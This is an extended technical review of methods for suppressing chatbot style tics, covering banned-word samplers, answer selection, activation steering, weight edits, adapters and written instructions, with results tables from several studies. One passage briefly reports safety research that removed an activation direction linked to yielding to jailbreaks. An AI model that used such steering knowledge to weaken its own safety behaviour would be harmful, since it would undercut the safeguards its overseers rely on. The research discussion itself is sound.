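The sampler matches whole words, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation". Each form of a word therefore needs its own entry, since banning "flickered" doesn't ban "flickering". Paech and colleagues cite a machine-translation benchmark in which models got around bans by using related word forms and slightly different spellings.

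Paraphrases of a construction are harder to list. Boggia includes "X? No. Y" and "X, or rather, Y" in the same family as "Not X. It is Y". The five expressions search for "not", a negative contraction or "no longer", so they would miss "A course? No. A journey" and "More than a course, this is a journey". The sampler could score 100% while the model kept using the same construction in different wording.

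Broader patterns catch more paraphrases but also flag more acceptable sentences. One of the five expressions already has a list of more than 30 words that cancel a match, including "right", "sure" and "remember". Boggia's Italian detector makes both kinds of error, so a sampler that suppressed everything it flagged would remove some ordinary contrasts and still leave roughly half of the genuine corrections.

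A sampler that backtracks needs a token to return to, and faults of rhythm and structure often don't have one. A paragraph may sound mechanical because its sentences are all about the same length, or because the last one repeats the first, even if each sentence is fine by itself. A program could measure sentence length or compare the two sentences, but replacing one word wouldn't repair the paragraph. The participial clauses that Reinhart and colleagues found so often in model text do have a starting point, but finding them reliably takes a program that analyses grammar.

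Tone is even harder to control, because flattery and false confidence can appear in almost any words. A list of phrases such as "great question" catches only the most obvious cases. A classifier trained on examples could in principle recognise unwanted tone or rhythm, and guided decoding could then make them less likely. This would cover more cases but give up the sampler's guarantee.

Another option is to let the model finish several answers and then choose one. The selector can then judge the whole text, including its structure, without having to predict the ending from the first few words. Boggia generated six Italian answers to each prompt and kept the one with the fewest corrections. This reduced the average density of corrections from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. The density was still 33.6 in promotional texts and 29.1 in arguments, both well above his rate for human-written arguments.

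The figures come from two prompts per genre, and the same detector both chose the answers and scored them, so the true reduction may be smaller. Selection also can't help when all six answers have the same fault. But the model wrote every selected answer without interference, and Boggia considers selection the gentlest of the methods he tried.

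## Steering internal activations

Activation steering might correct faults that search patterns miss, such as flattery or a mechanical rhythm, because it acts inside the model, before the model scores words. Its advocates argue that a style corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Someone who knows that direction could strengthen or weaken the style by adding a multiple of a single vector to the activations while the model writes. This requires no training and hardly slows the model down, and setting the multiple to zero restores the original behaviour.

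The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering works even if the hypothesis is only roughly true, as long as moving activations along a direction has predictable effects.

The current methods date from 2023. According to *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026), Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which takes the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) made the result more stable by averaging over many pairs. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifted only selected attention heads, each a small group of the model's attention matrices, to make answers more truthful.

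### Building and applying a vector

A developer runs two sets of texts through the model, one with the style and one without, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of the vector to each activation $h$:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

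A positive steering coefficient $c$ strengthens the style, and a negative one weakens it.

This example uses two dimensions, although real activations have thousands. Suppose that answers with the denial-and-upgrade construction have an average activation of (4, 7), and plain versions of the same answers average (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of an activation $h$ along this direction is $h \cdot \hat{r}$, which is 8 for the average answer with the construction and 3 for the average plain one.

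To weaken the construction, the developer can add a fixed amount, with $c = -1$, or subtract whatever component each activation has:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

The table shows what happens to an emphatic answer at (8, 4) and a plain one at (1, 3).

| Intervention | Emphatic answer | Its component | Plain answer | Its component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 4) | 8 | (1, 3) | 3 |
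| Add $-1 \times v$ | (5, 0) | 3 | (−2, −1) | −2 |
| Subtract the component | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

Subtracting a fixed amount brings the emphatic answer to the plain level but pushes the plain answer well below it. Subtracting the component treats both answers alike but leaves them below the level of ordinary plain prose, much as a ban can push a construction below the human rate. Moving each activation only as far as the plain average, a component of 3 in this example, would be better for calibration. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this idea in which the push at each token depends on how far its activation is from the target style's average. Even then, a component at the plain level wouldn't guarantee that a construction appears at the human rate, so the developer would still have to count how often it appears.

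### Layer, tokens and coefficient

Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) got the best results from about layer 15 onwards in Llama-2-7B-chat. Wang and colleagues steered layers 18 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that intervening in the first ten layers had little effect or harmed the text.

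The developer must also choose which tokens' activations to record. Some methods use only the last token of each text, while others average over the whole answer. Averaging covers more of the style, but it could dilute a tic that takes up five words in a long answer. Zhang and colleagues found that steering every new token during generation worked better than steering only the last token of the prompt.

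The coefficient has to be large enough to change the style but small enough not to disrupt the text. Its values aren't comparable between studies because the vectors are scaled differently. Zhang and colleagues multiply the vector as it is, while Wang and colleagues first scale it to length 1 and then use coefficients as large as 40.

### StyleVector

Zhang and colleagues developed StyleVector to imitate a particular person's writing. For each text the person had written, GPT-3.5 wrote a generic answer to the same prompt. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the person's texts and those for the generic ones.

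The researchers tested the method with Llama-2-7B-chat on six writing tasks. They compared it with the unmodified model, with a retrieval system that added two of the user's old texts to the prompt, and with rank-8 adapters trained for each user with SFT or DPO. The table shows ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with the user's real text.

| Task | Original model | Retrieval | SFT adapter | DPO adapter | StyleVector |
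|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Topic writing | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| Reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 0.283 |

StyleVector scored highest on every task. For abstracts, preparing a user's vector took 27 seconds, while training an SFT adapter took 132 seconds. The vector took up 0.01 MB and the adapter 17 MB.

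The paper reports an 8% relative improvement. The average gain over the original model is 8.6% on ROUGE-L and 7.8% on METEOR, but titles and tweets account for about three-quarters of the ROUGE-L gain. The gain for abstracts is 0.2%. The adapters are also a weak baseline, because on most tasks they barely improved on the original model or made it worse.

In one example, a user's headlines often contained a colon followed by "tips for" or "what parents need to know", and the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The researchers then had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines without colons and computed a new vector from the rewrites. With that vector, the model wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". This is only one case, but it shows that a vector can change a punctuation habit without changing the subject.

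The vector also captures the differences between human writing and GPT-3.5's. This is a drawback for imitating one person, but it might help reduce unwanted style. The average of many users' vectors might point from chatbot prose towards human prose in general, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Writing the direction into the weights

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, change the weights once instead of adding a vector at every step. They ran 10,000 instructions through a model with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction) that described a style, and averaged the differences in activation. They scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction $\hat{r}$. The edit then changes the matrices that write each layer's output:

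$$W' = W \pm k\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

This multiplies the component along $\hat{r}$ in each matrix's output by $1 \pm k$. The minus sign with $k = 1$ removes the component, and the plus sign with $k = 1.2$ makes it 2.2 times as large. A component of zero stays at zero, whereas adding a fixed vector can make it nonzero.

GPT-4 graded answers to 320 ordinary prompts in eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

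| Method | Quality (out of 10) | Answers in the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.89 | 0% |
| DPO on 10,000 examples per style | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit, $k = 1.0$ | 5.23 | 45% |
| Edit, $k$ tuned for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

The edit produced the style more consistently than DPO, with some loss of quality, but a system prompt was slightly more consistent still (99%). The edit was also very sensitive to $k$. The best values lay between 1.1 and 1.4, but at 1.0 fewer than half the answers had the style. This sensitivity would make it hard to bring a construction to the rate at which people use it.

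All eight styles involve adding a direction. The evidence for removing one comes from safety research, where Xu and Sheng subtracted a direction linked to giving in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This cut the share of unsafe answers to such prompts from 92% to 5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removing a direction can suppress a behaviour, but a style tic is a much narrower target. Xu and Sheng say single-vector edits work only for fairly general traits such as emotional tone. When they tried to give a model the persona of a botanist who specialised in orchids, its answers were inconsistent and lacked expertise.

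### Getting the direction from an adapter

Vectors built from pairs of texts have a weakness that Wang and colleagues call *content pollution*. If the formal texts are mostly about law and the informal ones about football, the difference between their activations contains both style and subject. Well-matched pairs avoid this but take a lot of work to make.

Causal-Steer instead compares two versions of the model on the same text. The researchers train one adapter on formal texts and another on informal ones, which need not match. They then run each text through the model with and without its adapter, and average the change in activations over the answer's tokens. To reduce noise, they keep the eight directions in which these changes vary most and take a kind of median that outliers hardly affect. At inference they add the resulting vector to the activations and don't use the adapters.

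The main test was to make explanations more or less technical. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the answers from 1 to 10, and a good method should produce high ratings when steering towards complex explanations and low ratings when steering towards simple ones. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Steered towards complex | Steered towards simple |
|---|---|---|
| CAA, last token only | 5.37 | 4.18 |
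| CAA, averaged over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 |
| Interpolating two fine-tuned models (CLMI) | 8.36 | 3.47 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 |
| Causal-Steer, last token only | 4.26 | 4.73 |
| Causal-Steer, trained on simple texts only | 8.40 | 2.80 |

Causal-Steer had the widest range, but most of its advantage over the original CAA came from averaging over tokens. CAA with averaging did nearly as well without any adapter. Causal-Steer's lead was clearer for formality, where it scored 8.61 when steered towards formal writing and averaged CAA scored 6.83.

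When Wang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards simple explanations, the explanations scored 4.06 out of 10 for scientific accuracy, compared with 7.26 for interpolation.

The version trained only on simple texts is the most relevant to style tics because it needs no examples of the opposite style. Boggia trained his adapter on plain sentences, using the same Qwen model, so a developer could turn that adapter into a steering vector in this way. Someone who already has a working adapter needs a reason to replace it, and Wang and colleagues point to steering's wider range. Interpolation broke down outside the two styles it had learned, while steering could go further in both directions. Calibration needs much less range, only a setting between the model's present style and a plain one.

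### Steering and fine-tuning as weight updates

Xu and Sheng's edit can also be written as a rank-1 adapter by setting $B = \hat{r}$, $A = \hat{r}^{\top}W$ and $\alpha = \pm k$ in the adapter formula, $W' = W + \alpha(BA)$. This adapter comes from averaging activations rather than from training.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe both methods with a single formula. A layer multiplies its input $h$ by weights $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, called the bias. Adapters change the weights, and steering changes the bias:

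$$h_{\text{next}} = (W + \alpha\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + c\,v)$$

In the formula, the adapter's contribution, $\alpha\,\Delta W\,h$, depends on the input, while the vector's contribution, $c\,v$, is the same for every input. A vector that discourages denials is therefore added at the same strength after "This is" in an advertisement and after "The pain is" in an answer to a patient. Later layers may respond differently to the vector in the two cases, but the vector itself can't vary with the context, as an adapter's contribution might.

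Xu and colleagues varied the strength of vectors, adapters and direct weight changes on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured *preference*, how strongly the model favours an answer with the target concept over one with its opposite, and *utility*, the total probability of those two acceptable answers. With all three methods, preference rose almost linearly at low strengths and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction. The researchers suggest that strong steering moves activations outside the region the model learned to handle in training. Their formula fits most of the curves closely ($R^2$ above 0.95), but it has up to nine adjustable constants, so a good fit isn't strong evidence for the explanation.

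The comparison also weakens the claim that steering needs no training. On a test of ten concepts with Gemma, scored from 0 to 2 by a language model, the difference-of-means vector reached 1.16. A vector trained with SFT reached 1.70, close to an SFT adapter's 1.76. On a test of psychopathic answers, the unmodified model scored 50%, the difference-of-means vector 53% and the trained vector 97%. Whether developers train the change therefore seems to matter more than whether they store it as a vector or an adapter.

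Fine-tuned weights can also be used to adjust the strength of a style. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite styles and added a multiple of the difference between their weights. Over seven combinations of task and style, the results deviated from a straight line about as much as when they averaged the two models' activations (0.73 for weights and 0.67 for activations on their error scale).

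Ostermann and colleagues still treat steering as a separate kind of adaptation because it changes behaviour locally and reversibly without updating the weights. In their literature review, they rate difference-based steering positively for reliability, specificity, efficiency and reversibility, but find mixed evidence on whether its effects carry over to new settings and whether several vectors combine well. An edit like Xu and Sheng's doesn't fit this division neatly, since it uses a steering direction but updates the weights.

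### Is a style one direction?

Successfully steering along a direction shows that it influences a style, but the direction may not capture all of that style. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations to distinguish users' texts from GPT-3.5's, and these reached an AUC above 0.85 at every layer (0.5 is guessing). But the classifiers could have relied on any difference between human and machine text, so a better test of personal style would be to distinguish between users writing on the same subject.

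Zhang and colleagues also say that one vector may mix vocabulary, sentence structure and the organisation of a text. Later work tries to separate these. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) builds a vector for each aspect from paraphrases that reverse only that aspect, such as figurative and literal versions of the same text, and then merges the vectors. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a set of vectors for different clusters of examples.

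Shen and colleagues varied the number of directions they edited in each selected attention head. Their combined score for style and truthfulness was 0.225 with 16 directions, 0.237 with 64 and 0.200 with 128. This suggests that a style can occupy many dimensions, but the gain from 16 to 64 is small and they report no result for one direction.

### What else a vector carries

Averaging over many pairs cancels differences that vary at random, such as the subject of each text, but not differences that always go the same way. Suppose a developer makes plain sentences by deleting the denial from emphatic ones. The plain versions will all be shorter, and many will sound less certain. If the three dimensions stood for emphasis, length and confidence, the vector might be (3, 2, 1). Subtracting it would reduce the emphasis but also make answers shorter and more hesitant.

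*Causal-Steer* uses the same text for both measurements, which removes differences between the texts but not everything the adapter learned from its training data. The interpolated models in that study produced answers of about 100 tokens, like their training texts, while other methods produced about 500, so a vector taken from such an adapter could also affect length. Some traits may also be linked. Even with *Causal-Steer*'s vectors, making explanations more technical made them more formal, and vice versa.

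The effect on truthfulness is more worrying. Shen and colleagues steered Qwen1.5-14B-Chat towards the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, and asked it questions that invite common misconceptions. Without edited directions, 68% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The share fell to 29% with CAA and 10% with ITI. The published shares in the main comparison are all multiples of 1/72, so the test probably had only 72 questions, but these drops are too large to be noise.

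The researchers traced the problem to attention heads that respond to both style and truth, where the two directions overlapped more than in other heads. Their remedy, StyliTruth, removes the style directions from the truth directions, then steers towards both at once. This raised the share of truthful and informative answers to 50%, compared with 32% when they steered towards both without separating the directions.

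Xu and Sheng found a smaller drop, of 3.4 points, on the same kind of questions in both models they tested. They suggest that their edit makes a model more likely to state unverified claims with confidence. Using fewer denials is a much smaller change than adopting an archaic literary style, so a vector against that one construction may do less harm. A developer can check a vector for some of these problems before using it, by building separate vectors for length and confidence and measuring how much they overlap with it.

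## Whether the methods beat a written instruction

Any chatbot user can ask the model to avoid a construction. A written instruction needs no training data, special software or access to the model's weights, and the user can delete it at any time. An adapter, sampler or steering vector is therefore worth using only if it works better than the instruction or does something the instruction can't.

Instructions to match a whole style often fall short. Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models overused participial clauses even when asked to continue a text in its own style. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert readers preferred human passages to those from models prompted with an author's excerpts. Removing a single tic is a narrower task, and a user can often describe the tic in one sentence.

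### Boggia's one-line instruction

Boggia tested such an instruction on three sizes of Claude. Each model wrote Italian speeches, promotional texts and argumentative essays on four topics, once from a neutral prompt and once from the same prompt with the instruction added, for 72 texts in all. The instruction asked the model to write affirmatively and avoid the denial-and-upgrade construction, and it listed examples such as *non X ma Y* ("not X but Y").

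| Genre | Density without the line | Density with the line | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essay | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

Each density comes from only 12 texts. The drop in essays is fairly convincing, but the drop in promotional texts could easily be chance.

Boggia's conclusion that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate holds only for their average. He puts the human rate at about 14 for Italian oratory and 12 for argument. With the instruction, the two larger models stopped using the construction altogether, so every remaining case came from the smallest model, Haiku. If the three models wrote about the same number of words, Haiku's density in essays was about $3 \times 17.2 \approx 52$, more than four times the human rate.

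Boggia expects a trained adapter to do better than a written instruction, and his adapter cut the construction by 98%. But he trained the adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the instruction only on Claude. Qwen might have followed the instruction as well as the larger Claude models did, or only partly, as Haiku did. Until someone tries the instruction on Qwen, we can't tell whether the adapter was necessary.

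The instruction also listed nearly the same forms that Boggia's detector counts. A model could score zero by switching to a form that neither includes, such as "More than a course, this is a journey". Boggia tested only single answers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) cites research in which models drift over long conversations, so an instruction that works in the first answer may have less effect in the thirtieth.

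### Does naming the pattern prompt it?

A common objection to written instructions is that they usually have to name the construction to avoid, which could backfire. A model's next word depends on the text before it, so telling it to avoid "not X, but Y" or not to call a character Elara might make that construction or name more likely.

Boggia's results are evidence against the strong version of this objection. His instruction spelled out the unwanted forms, and the average density of the construction still fell in every genre. All three models used it less.

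Naming the forms to avoid could still have weakened the instruction, perhaps more in Haiku than in the larger models. Boggia's instruction also asked for affirmative writing, so his test can't separate the effect of that request from the effect of the list. A better test would compare three instructions: one that only describes the wanted style ("say directly what each thing is"), one that only lists the forms to avoid, and one that does both.

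### Selecting or rewriting a finished draft

Boggia also tried having a model rewrite the finished draft in affirmative terms. This reduced the density from 59.9 to zero, compared with 20.9 for the best-of-6 selection described earlier.

He ranks the instruction above selection, but his figures don't support this. The instruction reduced the average density across the three genres from 42.9 to 15.0, a 65% cut. Selection also cut density by 65%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of texts.

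Rewriting also uses a written instruction, but the model receives it once a draft exists, so the model can work on the whole construction at once, as a rewriting adapter does. This may explain why rewriting removed every detected case, although the result comes from only two prompts per genre and Boggia doesn't name the model.

A density of zero is below the human rate, and Boggia says rewriting overcorrects. Rewriting could also delete a correction that a patient needs, so the user should compare the rewrite with the draft. Chakravorty didn't compare the rewriting adapters with a plain instruction to rewrite. Boggia's result suggests the instruction could compete well with them, at least for a construction the user can describe.

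### Steering and prompting on AxBench

Much of the debate about steering and prompting centres on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, explain how it works. The model receives an ordinary request and has to work an unrelated concept into its answer. A language model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the request ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

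$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three is zero, so is the overall score. The prompts in this test are more elaborate than Boggia's line because GPT-4o-mini writes a tailored instruction for each concept.

In the original tests, prompting beat all the steering methods. Two groups of steering researchers have since tried to close the gap by addressing the same weakness in ordinary steering vectors, which push every token equally hard regardless of context.

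Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a written instruction changes a model's activations. The change was large at some tokens and barely detectable at others. They therefore trained a replacement for the instruction, called PSR, that decides from each activation $h$ how hard to push along the vector $v$:

$$h' = h + c\,\max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

The model learns the weights $w$, the constant $b$ and the vector $v$. If $w \cdot h + b$ is negative at a token, PSR does nothing at that token. In principle, PSR could discourage a denial in an advertisement without affecting one in a doctor's answer.

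Jin and colleagues' method, FLAS, uses a small network that takes a description of the concept as input. The network moves each activation in three steps and can change direction between steps. It was trained on about 16,000 concepts and can steer towards new ones without further training.

The table shows AxBench scores for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using concepts that the trained methods had seen in training.

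| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Both new methods scored higher than prompting, but neither team reran the prompts, so they compared their results with scores from earlier papers. FLAS led prompting on concepts it had not seen in training by 0.253 on the smaller model (1.015 against 0.762), but by only 0.022 on the larger one (1.113 against 1.091). Jin and colleagues calculated that the choice of 100 test concepts alone could shift FLAS's score on the smaller model by about 0.04. The lead on the larger model is therefore too small to count as a win, especially since AxBench's list of unseen concepts isn't public and Jin and colleagues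 had to choose their own.

On the smaller model, FLAS also needed training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts before it did better on unseen concepts than prompting with a paragraph of instructions.

A more basic problem with using AxBench to judge methods for reducing tics is that it rewards a model for forcing a concept into an answer where it doesn't belong, which many users who complain about chatbot style want models to stop doing. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the concept is number formatting, and a user asks how to care for a wooden table. The FLAS answer assigned numbers to the tasks, with 1 for oiling, 2 for cleaning and 3 for polishing, and scored 1.5. The prompted model gave ordinary advice with a passing comparison to digits and scored 0. In another example, a user asks why stars are hard to see in the city. The FLAS answer contained figures that look invented,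 such as 181,000 artificial lights, and scored 1.2. The prompted answer explained light pollution and scored 0.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested 12 kinds of formatting instruction, such as dividing an answer into sections. This test is closer to style control because a program can check the result. With a written instruction, four models complied in 62 to 86% of cases. The best PSR version complied in 61 to 72%, and it beat the written instruction on only one of the four models. Some instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector can't convey that number. Combining the instruction with a single-layer version of PSR gave 83 to 93% compliance, though the answers became less coherent, by up to 6 points out of 100. On these tasks, steering was more useful alongside the instruction than in place of it.

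### Styles that are hard to steer or describe

Whether steering works depends a good deal on the style. Subbiah and colleagues built steering vectors for 36 writing preferences, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each preference, they looked for the setting that expressed it most strongly while a language model still rated the text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Bullet points, formal tone, informal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest preferences to steer for both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the ten hardest.

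Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect the whole text and that models already tend to use. Models readily use the denial-and-upgrade construction, but it takes up only one or two sentences. Steering easily produced rhetorical questions, which are just as local. This is mildly encouraging, but preventing unneeded uses of the denial-and-upgrade construction is a different task from producing a rhetorical question.

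The vectors also became less reliable in real writing tasks. Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned them on short general questions, then used them for summaries and emails. Many preferences became much weaker, especially in summaries, while one, tweet style, became stronger. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a different model judged the summaries and emails on a different scale. Still, a developer who tunes a vector on one kind of text should measure it again on every other kind.

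Steering has a clearer advantage when a style is hard to put into words. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* compared its steering method, A3S, with four kinds of prompting for rewriting text in the style of a particular Reddit user, Twitter user or long-form writer. Simple prompting scored well on style, but mainly because the models copied phrases from the sample text. When the researchers set those results aside, A3S on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest score on one measure of authorship in all three tests. Such copying matters much less when the aim is to avoid a construction the user can name than when it is to imitate someone.

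### Injection and removal

All these comparisons test *injection*, making a model show a property it would not otherwise show. Reducing a tic is *removal*, suppressing a property the model already shows. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested both, and the ranking of the methods reversed between them.

The researchers used four open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. In the injection test, the models had to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, into their response to a general prompt such as "Tell a story". For each combination of model, method and concept, the researchers generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens.

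They compared five methods:

- A written prompt told the model, for example, that it was a chatbot specialising in carrots.
- SFT trained a rank-2 adapter on 400 sentences about the concept.
- CAA added a difference-of-means vector for the concept.
- ITI shifted activations in a direction that a classifier had learned from texts with and without the concept.
- Linear AcT rescaled and shifted the activations so that their overall distribution matched the one for texts about the concept.

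The removal test used prompts designed to provoke toxic language. The steering methods used 356 toxic texts and 379 harmless ones as training data, and SFT used 455 examples in which a harmless continuation followed a toxic opening. The written instructions were to avoid toxic language or to write like a caring friend.

Another language model scored the texts from 0 to 2. The researchers also scored 1,200 injection texts and 200 removal texts, without knowing which method had produced them. Their agreement with the model was good for toxicity (kappa 0.86) and for the presence of the concept (0.78), and reasonable for fluency (0.62).

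Prompting and SFT were better than steering at injecting concepts. When steering did bring a concept into a base model's text, the text often became repetitive. Linear AcT, for example, made one model write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Macocco and colleagues mention that Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) reported the same kind of repetition in their study of steering in summarisation.

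On instruction-tuned models, steering barely introduced the target concept into the output, and the models still followed the original prompt well. Steering also became less effective as model size increased.

In the removal test, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting and SFT did. Instruction-tuned models were still hard to steer, but less so than in the injection test, and toxicity usually fell at least a little.

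| Task | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting a concept | Steering works but damages the text; prompting and SFT do better | Steering has almost no effect; prompting and SFT do better |
| Removing toxicity | Steering does better than prompting and SFT | Steering helps, sometimes only mildly |

Reducing a chatbot's tic belongs in the lower right cell. It is a removal task, which favours steering, but the model is instruction-tuned, which counts against steering. Macocco and colleagues tested only one kind of removal, so their results don't show which factor matters more for style.

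The resistance of instruction-tuned models may also depend on how researchers build the vector. Macocco and colleagues' versions of CAA and ITI use only the activation at the last token, which made CAA much weaker in Wang and colleagues' tests on an instruction-tuned Qwen model. However, Linear AcT, which averages over tokens, also failed to inject concepts into instruction-tuned models. Heyman and Vandeputte did steer such models successfully. On three undesirable personality traits, at the coherence level of ordinary prompting, PSR scored 84 to 96 out of 100, compared with 72 to 96 for prompting and 29 to 35 for a difference-of-means vector.

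### Measuring fluency

Steering's better result at removing toxicity would matter little if the steered text were unreadable. Macocco and colleagues' fluency scores come from the injection test, so they don't show how readable the detoxified text was. They do show that a popular measure of fluency can be misleading.

Researchers often check fluency with *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

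$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. Low perplexity is meant to indicate fluent text, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. One of Macocco and colleagues' texts is "carrots are carrot" repeated six times, and its perplexity is 4.3, while "What is the sound of the carrot?", which is good English, has a perplexity of 50.3.

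Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero. The *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. The repetitive carrot text has 3 different words out of 18, a ratio of about 0.17. The question about the carrot has 6 out of 7, or about 0.86.

The type-token ratio is useful for detecting text that has collapsed into repetition, but it does not measure good style. The formulaic "This is not a course. It is a journey" has a fairly high ratio of 7/9, or 0.78. Ornate vocabulary that many readers dislike can even raise the ratio. After SFT, one small model wrote about a carrot that thrived "beneath a secret tapestry of nutrient". Macocco and colleagues describe such texts as highly fluent and varied. Their training sentences came from the chatbot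 Mistral-7B-instruct, which may explain "tapestry", a familiar word in chatbot writing. The ratio also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so it is only fair for comparing texts of similar length.

*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* is one of the few studies that include prompting, an adapter and a logit bias. Its main measure is also perplexity, here meaning how well a simple statistical model of the target text predicted the output of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Asking for the style of *Don Quixote* improved this score by 76.7%, compared with 24.7% for the best bias setting. An adapter trained on news headlines improved the score for that style by 93.3%.

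The study concludes that the adapter was the most effective method, but it tested prompting only on *Don Quixote* and the adapter only on headlines, so the two percentages aren't comparable. It also treats a fall in the model's own perplexity, from 43.4 to 7.6 with prompting, as a gain in fluency, though the fall could mean better prose, more repetition or both. The study is reasonable evidence that a prompt imitates Cervantes better than this logit bias does, but weak evidence about anything else.

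### Why Boggia's results differ from Macocco's

Macocco and colleagues found prompting and SFT comparatively weak at removal, but Boggia used both to remove most instances of a construction. Four differences between the studies could explain the different results.

First, the tasks differ. Macocco and colleagues' prompts were designed to provoke toxic language, so the rest of the prompt worked against an instruction to be polite. Nothing in Boggia's prompts called for the denial-and-upgrade construction. A model can also drop that construction without changing what it says, whereas a harmless reply to a toxic prompt often requires different content. For these reasons alone, I would expect an instruction to work better in Boggia's test.

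The studies also used different models. Half of those Macocco and colleagues tested were base models, which don't reliably follow requests. Boggia gave his instruction to commercial chatbots, and the two larger ones followed it completely while the smallest followed it only in part. This suggests that much of his result with the instruction depends on how well the model follows instructions. That can't explain the success of his adapter, though, because he trained it on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is within the size range that Macocco and colleagues tested.

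Training may explain some of the difference between the adapters. Boggia trained at rank 32 for three epochs over 797 examples, or 2,391 examples in all. Macocco and colleagues trained at rank 2 and only on the attention matrices, a restriction that weakened adapters in the Thinking Machines experiments. Their paper gives the length of training as 30 steps in the main text and 30 epochs in the appendix. Thirty steps of 16 examples would cover 480 examples, far fewer than Boggia used. Thirty epochs over 455 examples would cover 13,650, nearly six times Boggia's total, so it is unclear which adapter had more training. Macocco and colleagues also chose the settings that worked best for injecting concepts such as carrots, and the best settings for removing toxicity may be different.

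The last difference is the detector. Boggia's program can miss a reworded correction, so some of Boggia's apparent success could come from corrections that were reworded rather than removed. Rewording alone is less likely to get past Macocco and colleagues' judge, which checks for hints of toxicity as well as explicit insults.

Boggia also didn't test steering. His results show that prompting and SFT can reduce a construction substantially, but steering might have done as well or better on the same texts.

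### An experiment that would settle it

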